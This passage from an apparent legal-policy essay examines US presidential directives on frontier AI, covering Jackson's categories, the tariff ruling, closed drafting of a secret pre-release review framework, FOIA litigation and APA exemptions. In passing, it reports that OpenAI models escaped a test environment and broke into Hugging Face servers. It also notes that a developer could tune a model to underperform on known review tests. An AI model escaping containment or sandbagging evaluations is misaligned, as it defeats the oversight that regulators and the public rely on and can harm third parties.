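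International law attaches strict conditions to such responses. The other side must have committed a wrong, and except in urgent cases the injured state must first give notice and demand that the wrong stop. The response must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and it must end when the wrong does. A defender of presidential action on frontier AI would have trouble meeting the first condition, because failing to pass a bill is not normally a wrong. Obama could at least point out that a minority had blocked a majority. Pozen warns that some unilateral measures remedy nothing and that others are illegal regardless. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against another of Pozen's examples, appointments Obama had made while the Senate was holding only token sessions.

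### Frontier AI in Jackson's categories

In court, presidents' lawyers usually argue that Congress authorised an action, and seldom that the president may act because Congress has not. Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power explain why. A president whom Congress has authorised to act has the powers of the office plus all that Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, which Jackson called the zone of twilight, the president has only the powers of the office and any shared with Congress, and Jackson expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory. Presidential power is weakest when the president defies Congress, because it is then reduced by whatever power Congress has over the subject. Truman's seizure of the steel mills fell into this last category because Congress had considered and rejected giving the government such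 a power in 1947.

| Measure | What Congress has done | Where the measure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 | Allowed the president to collect information under the Defense Production Act | Highest category if the Act covers AI models; otherwise the zone of twilight |
| Voluntary framework | Passed no statute on it | Needs little authority as long as it binds only officials |
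| Letter of 12 June 2026 | Gave Commerce power over exports in 2018 | Highest category if remote access is an export; otherwise the zone of twilight at best |
| An order that by itself cancelled state AI laws | The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on such laws | Probably the lowest category |

The last row is hypothetical, since Trump's order of December 2025 claimed no such power. The other rows show that the zone of twilight matters little for AI. It fits the gap-filling argument in theory, but in practice the legality of a measure that binds a developer tends to depend on how an older statute is read.

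### What the tariff ruling implies

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise any tariffs. The Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat take many steps, such as blocking transactions and regulating imports. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had then imposed tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from all trading partners.

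All six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, which Mehra had raised against Biden's order, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Roberts found it significant that no president had used the Act for tariffs in half a century. In response to the government's argument that judges should read emergency laws generously, he quoted Jackson's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that dozens of emergencies under the Act remain in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

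Kagan voted with the majority but thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough to decide the case. Her vote is consistent with her article, in which she argued that presidents must stay within the limits of the statutes they use.

The ruling leaves open whether Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models. Tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution lets only Congress impose in peacetime, and Roberts declined to say how judges should read statutes on other foreign matters, where presidents have some authority of their own. The 2018 law also plainly covers exports, whereas the 1977 Act never mentions tariffs. Still, a developer could use the case to argue that controlling who may type questions into a model is a new and much larger use of an is-informed letter than stopping shipments of chips. For at least three justices, calling the situation an emergency would not make up for doubtful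 wording. The three who relied on ordinary interpretation would still ask whether an answer on a screen is an export.

Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, argued that judges are more sympathetic to new readings of old laws in fields where Congress has shown that it cannot legislate. The Court showed no such sympathy in the tariff case, but that case is a poor test because Congress has passed many tariff statutes. In a separate opinion, Gorsuch accepted that legislating "can be hard and take time" and thought the framers intended this. He also cited Hamilton's description of regulating foreign trade as a legislative power. Export control is a form of trade regulation, so Hamilton's praise of energy in the executive is a better argument for a president enforcing export law vigorously than for a president extending it.

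### What voters choose and what they can see

A presidential election is weak evidence of what the public wants on AI. Trump could cite his 2024 platform when he repealed Biden's order, but voters were choosing between two candidates on every issue at once. They could hardly have foreseen the letter of June 2026, which required a licence where Biden had required only reports. It is hard to justify both the repeal and the letter by appealing to the 2024 mandate.

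Kagan's version of the premise is stronger here. Trump's officials could say that they responded to a danger that appeared after the election, and that voters can judge the response later. But Trump cannot run again. Kagan anticipated this problem and argued that a second-term president still needs public support to get things done, help a chosen successor and leave a good reputation. These motives are real but weaker than the wish to keep one's job, and her article includes a counterexample in the pardons Clinton issued on his last day in office. Voters can also punish the president's party, but they cannot vote on its AI policy separately from the rest of its record.

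Voters can punish only what they know about. Kagan made openness a condition of her argument. She preferred Clinton's public directives to Reagan's confidential methods, because a president whose role is hidden has more freedom to favour narrow interests. Presidential action on frontier AI has met that condition only in part. Trump signed the order of 2 June, and anyone can read it in the Federal Register. But the framework is secret, the letter to Anthropic was confidential, and even members of the House had to ask who would decide on Fable's return. Voters can therefore see who decided on the order, but mostly not who decided on the measures that restricted companies.

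Ahmed, Menand and Rosenblum (2024), in *The Making of Presidential Administration*, think the problem goes deeper than secrecy. Through the 1970s, they argue, presidents gained control over agencies by statute, and Congress often made the new powers temporary or conditional. They call this arrangement "administration under law". In 1981 Reagan claimed authority directly from the Constitution to stop agencies from issuing major rules without White House approval. Many in Congress called the claim baseless, but Supreme Court rulings on other matters weakened Congress's position, and Clinton later kept the system. In their view, Kagan presented the result of a political fight as natural progress. They warn of a "plebiscitary" president, one who treats a single national vote as consent to whatever follows.

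Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, adds that Kagan barely engaged with the Administrative Procedure Act. Kovacs reads the 1946 Act as a bargain in which all three branches accepted that agencies would make policy under broad delegations, provided they followed set procedures and answered to the courts. A president who takes over an agency's decisions can use the delegated power without meeting those conditions. Kovacs believes this has helped move the United States towards authoritarian government.

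In answer to the larger charge, Kagan's defenders can fairly say that she described the president as one of several influences on agencies, and that judges have continued to rule against presidents, as they did over the tariffs and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They have less to say about the bargain, because neither of the safeguards Kovacs describes, set procedures and court review, had any effect on the letter that restricted Fable.

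### What Congress's silence means

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, argued for leaving the matter to Congress in testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, called Biden's order the third longest in American history, 88 times the length of the median one. He counted 136 tasks in it for federal officials, including 11 proposed regulations and 32 new guidance documents. He said that changing the whole government's role in a field of domestic policy was "traditionally and constitutionally Congress's job". He accepted, however, that a president may tell agencies how to use AI themselves and may ask them to gather information.

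Chilson argues that Congress was already working on AI, with 78 bills before it, and that a president may not take over a decision just because legislators are making it carefully. A defender of the order can reply that introducing a bill takes a member almost no effort. By December 2026 Congress still had not passed a general AI statute, and at some point careful deliberation amounts to a failure to decide.

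It is hard to tell when congressional inaction justifies a presidential order, because Congress may not legislate for several reasons. Some members think any federal rule would do more harm than good, and others want to leave the subject to the states. For them, passing nothing is the right result, and a president who issues an order overrides their choice. The order fills a gap only if most members want a federal rule but cannot agree on its terms or get it past a minority. The gap-filling argument assumes that this has happened, which the absence of legislation alone cannot establish.

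Divided government, the usual explanation for deadlock, also fits 2026 less well than it fitted the 1990s. Kagan was writing about a president whose opponents controlled Congress. In 2025 and 2026 Republicans held both houses, so Trump was more likely to get a statute than Clinton or Obama had been for most of their time in office. Senate Democrats could still filibuster a bill, which supports Trump's case for acting alone. But a president can claim necessity more convincingly if he has sought a statute from a friendly Congress and failed to get one than if he began with an order.

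### How much time there was

New frontier models come out faster than Congress normally legislates. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by 9 July the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd–Frank Act, its main reform of financial regulation. At that pace, a statute begun when Anthropic announced Mythos would become law in early 2028. Congress has taken much longer in some fields. Freeman and Spence mention a period of about fifty years in which it repeatedly turned down the communications regulator's requests for a modern statute.

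In *The Executive Unbound*, law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislators hand broad powers to the executive because they cannot foresee a crisis well enough to write rules for it, and lack the time and information to manage it when it comes. They draw on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, but Congress voted in both cases. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks and the bank rescue 18 days after Lehman failed. Many people think those statutes gave the executive too much power, but the president did not have to act without a statute.

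The AI directives were not very quick either. Trump signed his order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and officials needed another two months to finish the framework. By then Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on general release. The fastest measure of the summer was the letter of 12 June, which Commerce based on a law Congress passed in 2018. If the legal reading behind the letter was sound, Congress can authorize fast action in advance. It could give an agency standing power to examine any model above a certain level of capability, and would not need to pass a new statute for each new model.

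The argument from urgency also depends on when the government first recognized the risk. Officials may have had only days to deal with a weakness in Fable's safeguards, but Biden's order had identified powerful models as a security risk in October 2023. Congress could have taken 22 months to legislate, as it did for Dodd–Frank, and finished by August 2025, well before Mythos. Urgency is therefore a good reason for a short order about a new model, but a much weaker reason for governing the whole field by directive three years after the first such order.

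### What cancelling an order leaves behind

A president can cancel an order with a signature, but some of its effects remain. Freeman and Spence point out that once companies have adapted to a new policy, its consequences are hard to reverse, so Congress no longer has the choice it would have had at the start. Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future models outlasted the export controls that led to it. An executive measure is also harder for Congress to undo than for a president. In the tariff case, Roberts noted that Congress needs enough votes to override a veto if it wants to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

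The ease of changing a directive can also be a disadvantage. Gorsuch argued in the same case that statutes tend to last because they need broad support to pass, which allows people to plan. Importers lacked that stability in 2025, when Trump set a tariff of 34 per cent on Chinese goods, raised it to 84 per cent less than a week later, and raised it again to 125 per cent the next day. A developer that spends months preparing a model for release has similar reasons to want rules that will still apply when the model is finished.

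Defenders of quick action can answer that the harm from acting too late may be permanent. Anthropic's customers lost Fable for 18 days and then got it back. If a foreign intelligence service had used the model to break into an electricity grid, no later decision could have undone the damage. This argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. Fable runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the company switched it off soon after the letter arrived. Officials can ask for better evidence before acting against a model of that kind, since they can still stop access after its release.

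## Who is heard when a directive is written

People outside the government often have useful evidence about an AI model. When Commerce restricted Fable in June 2026, for example, independent security researchers could have checked whether the weakness in its safeguards was as serious as officials believed. Democracies usually hear from such people through public deliberation, as when agencies open a proposed rule to notice and comment.

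### What public deliberation is for

Deliberation makes officials give reasons to people who do not work for them. Theorists of deliberative democracy, such as Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, argue that anyone who makes a binding decision owes the people bound by it reasons they could accept as fair, even if they would have decided differently. Officials who expect to defend their claims in public are also more likely to drop weak ones.

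Officials also learn things they did not know from the people they consult. The June 2026 order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those it is meant to help. In The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), the essayist Stephen Pimentel objects that such institutions have no staff with security clearances and could not use classified advice on defending their systems. Rural hospital administrators could have told the drafters whether this was true of their hospitals.

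A public process also leaves a record. If officials publish a proposal, the comments on it and their replies to the comments, critics can later find out what the officials knew and which warnings they dismissed. The record also helps later presidents. Trump and Biden have each left AI directives that a successor may want to keep, change or cancel, and that choice is easier if the successor can see why officials picked one option over another.

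Public deliberation takes time, and it can still favour insiders because companies with large legal departments tend to write the longest comments. Advisers may also speak more frankly in private, and Hamilton counted secrecy, along with speed, among the advantages of a single executive. These are good reasons not to hold a public consultation on every memorandum, but they are weaker when a measure determines who may use a new technology and when.

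### How a draft moves through the government

A directive usually starts with White House staff or with an agency that wants the president's backing. Whoever starts it agrees on the aim with the main agencies involved, and the draft then goes through the usual agency comments and legal review. Agencies can object to the text, and they often know the subject better than the White House. This is real deliberation, but everyone who takes part works for the president, and the public normally sees only the signed text.

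The president and officials choose which outsiders to hear when they write a directive. Staff may invite executives to a briefing, an agency may consult groups it already knows, and an executive who has the president's phone number may call. Nobody has a right to be heard, because the legal duty to take comments applies to agencies, not the president. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that give the executive branch collective advice to hold open meetings and have a balanced membership, but officials can usually avoid it by asking each company for its own views. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, does not cover the records of the president's closest advisers.

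White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for Executive Order 14409 in late April 2026, about five weeks before Trump signed it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In early May a White House official dismissed talk of possible executive orders as "speculation". The three companies could therefore respond to plans that the White House would not confirm publicly.

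The industry may have changed the directive while it was being drafted. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that the drafters cut the government's period of access to a new model from 90 days to 30, and that this did much to win over sceptical companies. Thirty days may well be the better number, but security researchers who thought it too short, or smaller firms that thought even 30 days too long, had no chance to argue their case before the decision was made.

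### Two administrations that asked the public

Presidents can consult more widely when they choose to. On 6 February 2025 the White House science office and the National Science Foundation invited anyone to suggest what should go into the AI Action Plan, the strategy Trump called for in Executive Order 14179. They received 10,068 comments by the 15 March deadline and published them in April. Trump released the plan in July.

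It is much harder to tell whether the comments made a difference. The government asked an open question and did not publish a draft, so there is no earlier text to compare with the final plan. Officials also did not have to say which suggestions they accepted. On copyright, for example, artists and publishers asked the government to protect their work from AI companies that wanted to train models on it, while OpenAI and Google asked for the freedom to use such material. The plan did not deal with the issue, and neither side learned why. Even where the plan matched a company's comment, officials might have reached the same view without it.

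Biden's officials drafted Executive Order 14110 in private, like other orders, but Biden built public consultation into some of the work that followed. He told the Commerce Department to seek views from companies, academics and civil society on models whose weights anyone can download. Commerce received more than 300 comments in early 2024. In July it published a report that discussed the evidence on both sides, so readers could follow its reasoning and dispute it. The report advised against restricting such models for now and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The Office of Management and Budget also published a draft of its rules on how agencies should use AI and took comments for about a month.

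The public had less say in the part of Biden's order that placed a legal duty on developers. In early 2024, Commerce began requiring the companies with the largest models to report to it, but it did not propose a rule on the subject for public comment until that September. Under both presidents, then, the public had more say on strategy and reports than on measures that bound particular companies.

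| Process | Who could give views | What they could respond to | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce report on downloadable models, 2024 | Anyone | Detailed questions | Comments and a reasoned report |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Anyone | An open question | Comments and the plan |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | At least three AI developers | Early plans | The signed order |
| Voluntary framework, 2026 | Invited companies | A draft text | Nothing official |

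Far more people took part in the public consultations than in the private talks of 2026, but the private talks provide the clearest sign that outsiders changed a text. A large number of comments is therefore weak evidence that anyone listened. Critics who want to show that officials ignored the comments on the Action Plan can at least read them.

### Writing the framework with the developers

In Executive Order 14409, Trump told agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and, as Just Security notes, mentioned no other group for that work. Elsewhere in the order, he named operators of critical infrastructure as partners in a clearinghouse for software flaws, which officials later called GOLD EAGLE, so the drafters had thought about wider participation there.

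Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said the administration was in touch with "many more" companies. Microsoft and some smaller firms attended the 4 August meeting, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). By then, however, the text was finished. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies in the room have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

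The public knows about the framework only through leaks. It reportedly covers models that have state-of-the-art abilities, pose a risk to national security and are closed-source, meaning that the developer does not release the weights. People briefed on the text said it defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". One of them told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials from several agencies are to review each model, and during the review the developer must keep it in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access.

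Each of these points affects people who had no part in the drafting. Nolan reports that smaller laboratories and those with downloadable models worry about being left out, because customers may prefer a closed model that looks "government-approved". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* cites industry sources who worry that other firms may stay away because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. If so, secrecy undermines the framework's purpose, since a voluntary review can find dangers only in the models that developers submit.

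Closed drafting may also have left a gap in the framework. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that the finished framework had no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models. The drafters may have considered and rejected such a process, or they may not have had time, because the break-in came to light shortly before their deadline. Outside safety researchers would almost certainly have raised the question. On 26 August OpenAI and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong, but the researchers working on remedies could not find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

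### The campaign for publication

On 3 August a White House official accepted that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that the June order does not require publication. The White House did not tell Semafor why it wanted secrecy. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling". Yet officials also told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

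Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that counts as an agency under the Act, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Three weeks after the requests, no agency had produced any records, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

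The organisation sued all four on 1 September and asked the court to order a response by the end of the month. It argued that the documents would quickly lose their value, because developers were already putting new models through the review and California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists a supporting declaration from Josh Becker, a California state senator, along with those of several other outsiders.

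Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secrecy undermines accountability. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, "courts cannot review action they cannot identify", and a company that officials exclude cannot find out why. This part of the argument is hard to answer. The complaint goes too far when it treats the lack of a statute as a defect in everything the administration has done. Officials need little legal authority to examine a model that a developer hands over freely, although only someone who has read the terms can judge how free that choice is.

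Eight days after the lawsuit, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology headed the list of signatories. Others included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets and small government, and progressive groups such as Public Citizen, Demand Progress and the Center for American Progress (ARI, 2026). These organisations disagree about how much the government should regulate AI.

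The advocacy groups that signed the letter praised the administration's aims and accepted that it might have to withhold some portions of the framework for national security. But they said it had an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation. They argued that sharing the text only with the largest companies could strengthen their hold on the market, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. The letter is poor evidence of what the wider public thinks, but it makes the demand for publication hard to explain as opposition to Trump or a wish for heavier regulation.

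CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner found the same in mid-October. On 1 October Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called for closer collaboration between government and industry and warned against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). His emphasis on industry helps to explain why the administration consulted companies first, but not why nobody else may read what the two sides agreed on.

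### The reply of 30 October

In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. It covered the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, the terms companies receive for GOLD EAGLE, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal.

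The government did supply an index with a short description of each record, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, includes a discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel.
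- The other 28 records, which run to 46 pages, are emails and one Commerce letter that told AI laboratories which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

This list shows that officials were still clearing early users of new models in mid-September, more than two months after the public release of GPT-5.6. The government's part in choosing early customers was therefore more than a brief response to the events of June, though this does not prove that a developer needed permission for a general release. The legal basis remains unclear. The only record the government offered on it is a draft written nine days before Trump signed the order, and the signed order names no particular statute.

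The government relied on four of FOIA's exemptions, and some fit better than others. It applied Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, to the 28 messages because it had drawn the partners' names from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping such lists from competitors.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The government says disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. Agencies can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under stricter conditions. Part of the text may quote the threshold for covered models, which Trump's order classifies. That would normally justify blacking out a few lines, but the government claims it cannot separate any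 part of the document for release.

The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3, which applies when another statute forbids disclosure. That law protects cyber threat information that companies share with officials. It does not obviously cover rules that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including communications with the president, and a recent precedent helps the government. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to order the release of plans on access to voting that President Biden had asked agencies to prepare (King, 2025, *DC Circuit*). A conservative group had sought those plans, so the rule has protected presidents of both parties. Agencies also prepared the framework at a president's request. It differs from the voting plans because officials have shown it to private companies, which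 makes it harder to describe as internal, and because it appears to be in use. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency cannot withhold rules it has adopted by calling them part of its deliberations, although the privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents.

A judge would examine the refusal afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and expect the agency to justify each one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado set out this usual standard in an unrelated case. However, judges tend to defer to officials on how disclosure might harm national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it wrote on 6 November, and none appears to have followed by early December.

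### What the need for secret tests can justify

The best reason for secrecy is to protect the tests. A developer that knows the exact tasks in a hacking test can train its model to do badly on them and avoid the review, or fix only the weaknesses the test would find. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the same tasks which methods of attack American officials fear most and which they have overlooked. The NSA can reasonably keep the tasks secret, and Protect Democracy did not ask for them.

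Whether to publish the threshold at which a model counts as covered is harder to decide. Publishing it might help a developer stay just below it. But the June order lets officials share the threshold with developers, who are best placed to exploit it. If they do, secrecy mostly keeps it from competitors, researchers and foreign governments. Only foreign governments raise a clear security problem, which officials could reduce by describing the threshold in general terms.

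The argument also does not obviously extend to the procedure. Outsiders could know which office leads a review, how long it may take and what happens when officials and a developer disagree, without learning anything about the tests. The Federal Reserve has long made a similar distinction in its stress tests of large banks. It published the rules, the economic scenarios and each bank's results, but withheld details of its models so that banks could not tailor their loans to the models.

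Officials could also disclose the criteria for choosing trusted partners. They could keep secret the name of a power company that hackers would otherwise target and still say what qualifies one for early access. Secret criteria make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other's. It has no evidence that this has happened, but under the present rules voters would have no way of finding out.

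The government can also argue that companies may hand over a model more readily if they trust officials to protect their trade secrets, and that a leak could make the next developer refuse. This is a reason to keep what companies submit confidential, but hardly a reason to hide the terms on which the government receives it. Such terms are usually public when officials deal with confidential material from businesses.

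Secrecy about the legal basis is the hardest to defend. Naming the statute behind a decision reveals nothing about how the NSA tests a model, and a company that doesn't know the statute cannot tell whether it is free to refuse. Secrecy about appeals is just as hard to defend. A hospital network or security firm that officials reject as a trusted partner has no published criteria to cite and no known office to write to.

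## Exemption from notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires an agency proposing a rule to publish which statute it is relying on and where to send objections. If officials had set up the trusted-partner scheme by ordinary rulemaking, a rejected hospital network would have this information. But the Act has wide exemptions, other statutes add more, and most federal measures on frontier AI have fallen under at least one.

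### The ordinary path of a rule

Section 553 of the APA, as printed in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, sets out how agencies make rules. An agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register that names its legal authority and gives either the text of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. "Interested persons" may then submit data, views or arguments. After considering them, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Anyone with an interest may also petition the agency to issue, change or repeal a rule.

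Courts have made these duties more demanding than they appear. Judges can set aside an entire rule as arbitrary or capricious, including when the agency has not answered an important objection. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend a federal plan to cut ozone pollution because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly answered commenters who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out.

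### The president is not an agency

The notice-and-comment requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) do not apply to the president. The APA's definition of an agency does not mention the president, and the Supreme Court settled the question in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts had lost a House seat after the Commerce Department decided to count federal employees serving overseas, most of them military, in their home states. The Court held that the final act was the president's, because the president sends the census figures to Congress, and that the APA does not cover presidents unless Congress expressly says so.

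Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had violated the procedures in the base-closure statute. The Court refused to treat every violation of a statute as a violation of the Constitution. It added that when a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, judges cannot review how the president used it.

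These rulings explain why the public had no right to comment on Executive Order 14110 or Executive Order 14409, and why nobody can challenge either order in court for being badly reasoned. But they cover only the president's own acts. A department that issues a rule to carry out an order is still an agency and needs its own exemption. *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court* (Sylvain, 2025) makes this point about the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both received tasks under the order against state AI laws.

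### Military and foreign affairs

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". The next clause excludes agency management, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. The APA therefore does not require public comment on rules about what the government buys, although a separate procurement statute often does.

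The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so its classified tests of AI models fit the military exemption easily. The scope of the "foreign affairs" exemption is less clear. Almost any rule about foreigners has some effect on foreign relations, and several courts have held that this effect alone does not exempt immigration rules. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington struck down a restriction on asylum partly because he thought its connection with diplomacy was too indirect for the exemption to apply.

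In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio published a much broader view, determining that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. If courts agreed, almost any rule on foreign access to an AI model would qualify for the exemption. They do not have to agree, because an official's determination does not settle what a statute means.

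People who study the exemption have long thought it too broad. *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, accepts that government must be quick and cheap enough to work, but argues that the public's interest in having an early say should be given real weight too. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, proposed exempting only matters that an executive order requires officials to keep secret.

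### Guidance and good cause

Agencies can also skip notice and comment for rules about their own organisation, interpretations of existing law and general statements of policy. The Congressional Research Service (2016) explains that these are exempt because none of them binds the public with the force of law. They can still change what companies do. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance warning that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating export controls. The department took no comments because it presented the guidance as a description of existing rules. Even so, few companies with business in America would have ignored it.

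A court may decide that what an agency calls a policy statement is really a rule, and needed comment, if officials treat it as binding and companies have to obey it. This gives the dispute over de facto licensing some legal importance. Agencies wrote the voluntary framework, so the president's own exemption does not cover it. Officials would probably defend the framework as a description of how they deal with developers who choose to take part. To win, a challenger would have to prove that developers have no real choice, which is difficult while the text is secret and the companies that have read it depend on the goodwill of the officials who run it.

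An agency may also skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find the procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish that finding with its reasons, which a court can then review. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted this justification for rules that let the government revoke the licences of pilots it considered a security risk, because the attacks of September 2001 were recent and another seemed possible. In 2012 the same court rejected it for a rule allowing an engine manufacturer to pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke a pollution standard. The agency had wanted to rescue one company from a problem the company had long foreseen.

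Officials who had just discovered that a new model could break into power grids would have a good argument for a temporary rule, but the argument would weaken the longer the rule stayed in place. Presidents can also push agencies to use this exemption more. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to rely on good cause when repealing rules they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions.

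### The export control exemption

Commerce did not need any of these exemptions for its measures on AI exports, because Congress had given it a broader one. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50, exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from section 553, most of the APA's other procedures, and sections 701 through 706, under which people normally sue agencies. Commerce can therefore impose a control without proposing it first, responding to comments or waiting 30 days, and no court can apply the usual test of whether its reasoning was arbitrary.

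Congress kept two exceptions. One is that Commerce can impose civil penalties only after a hearing. A developer would have to violate an order and risk the penalty to get that hearing, so the exception is of little use to a company that wants to obey the law and find out whether the order is lawful.

The same section requires the president to notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance of proposed amendments to the export regulations and to explain them. Commerce could argue that an is-informed letter does not amend the regulations because it applies an existing one to a single company. On that view, even this small duty did not apply to the June 2026 letter.

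Section 4821 omits a clause that followed the same exemption in the earlier export control statute, which is preserved in an old appendix to the U.S. Code. The clause stated Congress's intent that, where practicable, Commerce should issue controls in proposed form and let the public comment before the controls took effect. Courts could hardly enforce a statement of intent, but officials at least had to explain to themselves why they were departing from it.

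However, the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, which Lutnick cited in his letter to Anthropic, requires the government to identify such technologies through a process that includes a notice and comment period. The section then allows interim controls on them. Anthropic could have argued that this process had to come before the letter, and Commerce could have answered that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for comments. The wording seems to favour Anthropic, but no court has ruled on the point for an AI model.

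### The Defense Production Act's own comment rule

Congress replaced the APA's procedure with a shorter one for regulations under the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to impose reporting duties. Section 4559 of Title 50 exempts these regulations from sections 551 through 559 of the APA, but an agency must still publish a regulation and allow at least 30 days for comment. The agency can waive these requirements in "urgent and compelling circumstances", but only for a temporary regulation that it publishes with its reasons. It must then take comments before making the regulation final.

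This procedure is stricter than the APA in one respect. The agency must consider all comments and publish written responses with the final regulation, whereas the text of the APA requires only a concise general statement. Congress also kept sections 701 through 706 of the APA in force, so a company can ask a court to review a regulation in the normal way, an option that the export control law removes.

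In 1992 Congress introduced this public procedure, which is open to everyone. Before then, an agency only had to declare that it had consulted industry representatives or that special circumstances had prevented it from doing so. Those consultations were private and nobody could check them, and an inaccurate declaration did not invalidate a regulation.

The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but was due to expire on 11 December. Most of it lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has lately done for only months at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a law passed in November 2025, after the Act's 30 September expiry date, extended it to 30 January 2026. A later extension moved the date to 30 September 2026. The current extension, to 11 December, is a two-line amendment in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional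 Record, 2026). The Senate passed that bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). A separate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would extend the Act by five years.

The comment rule and the power to demand information are not among the few sections of the Act that continue after its expiry date. If the Act lapsed, a president who wanted to bring back Biden's reporting duties would have no obvious statute to base them on. A lapse would not clearly affect Executive Order 14409, which names no statute.

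### Three AI measures
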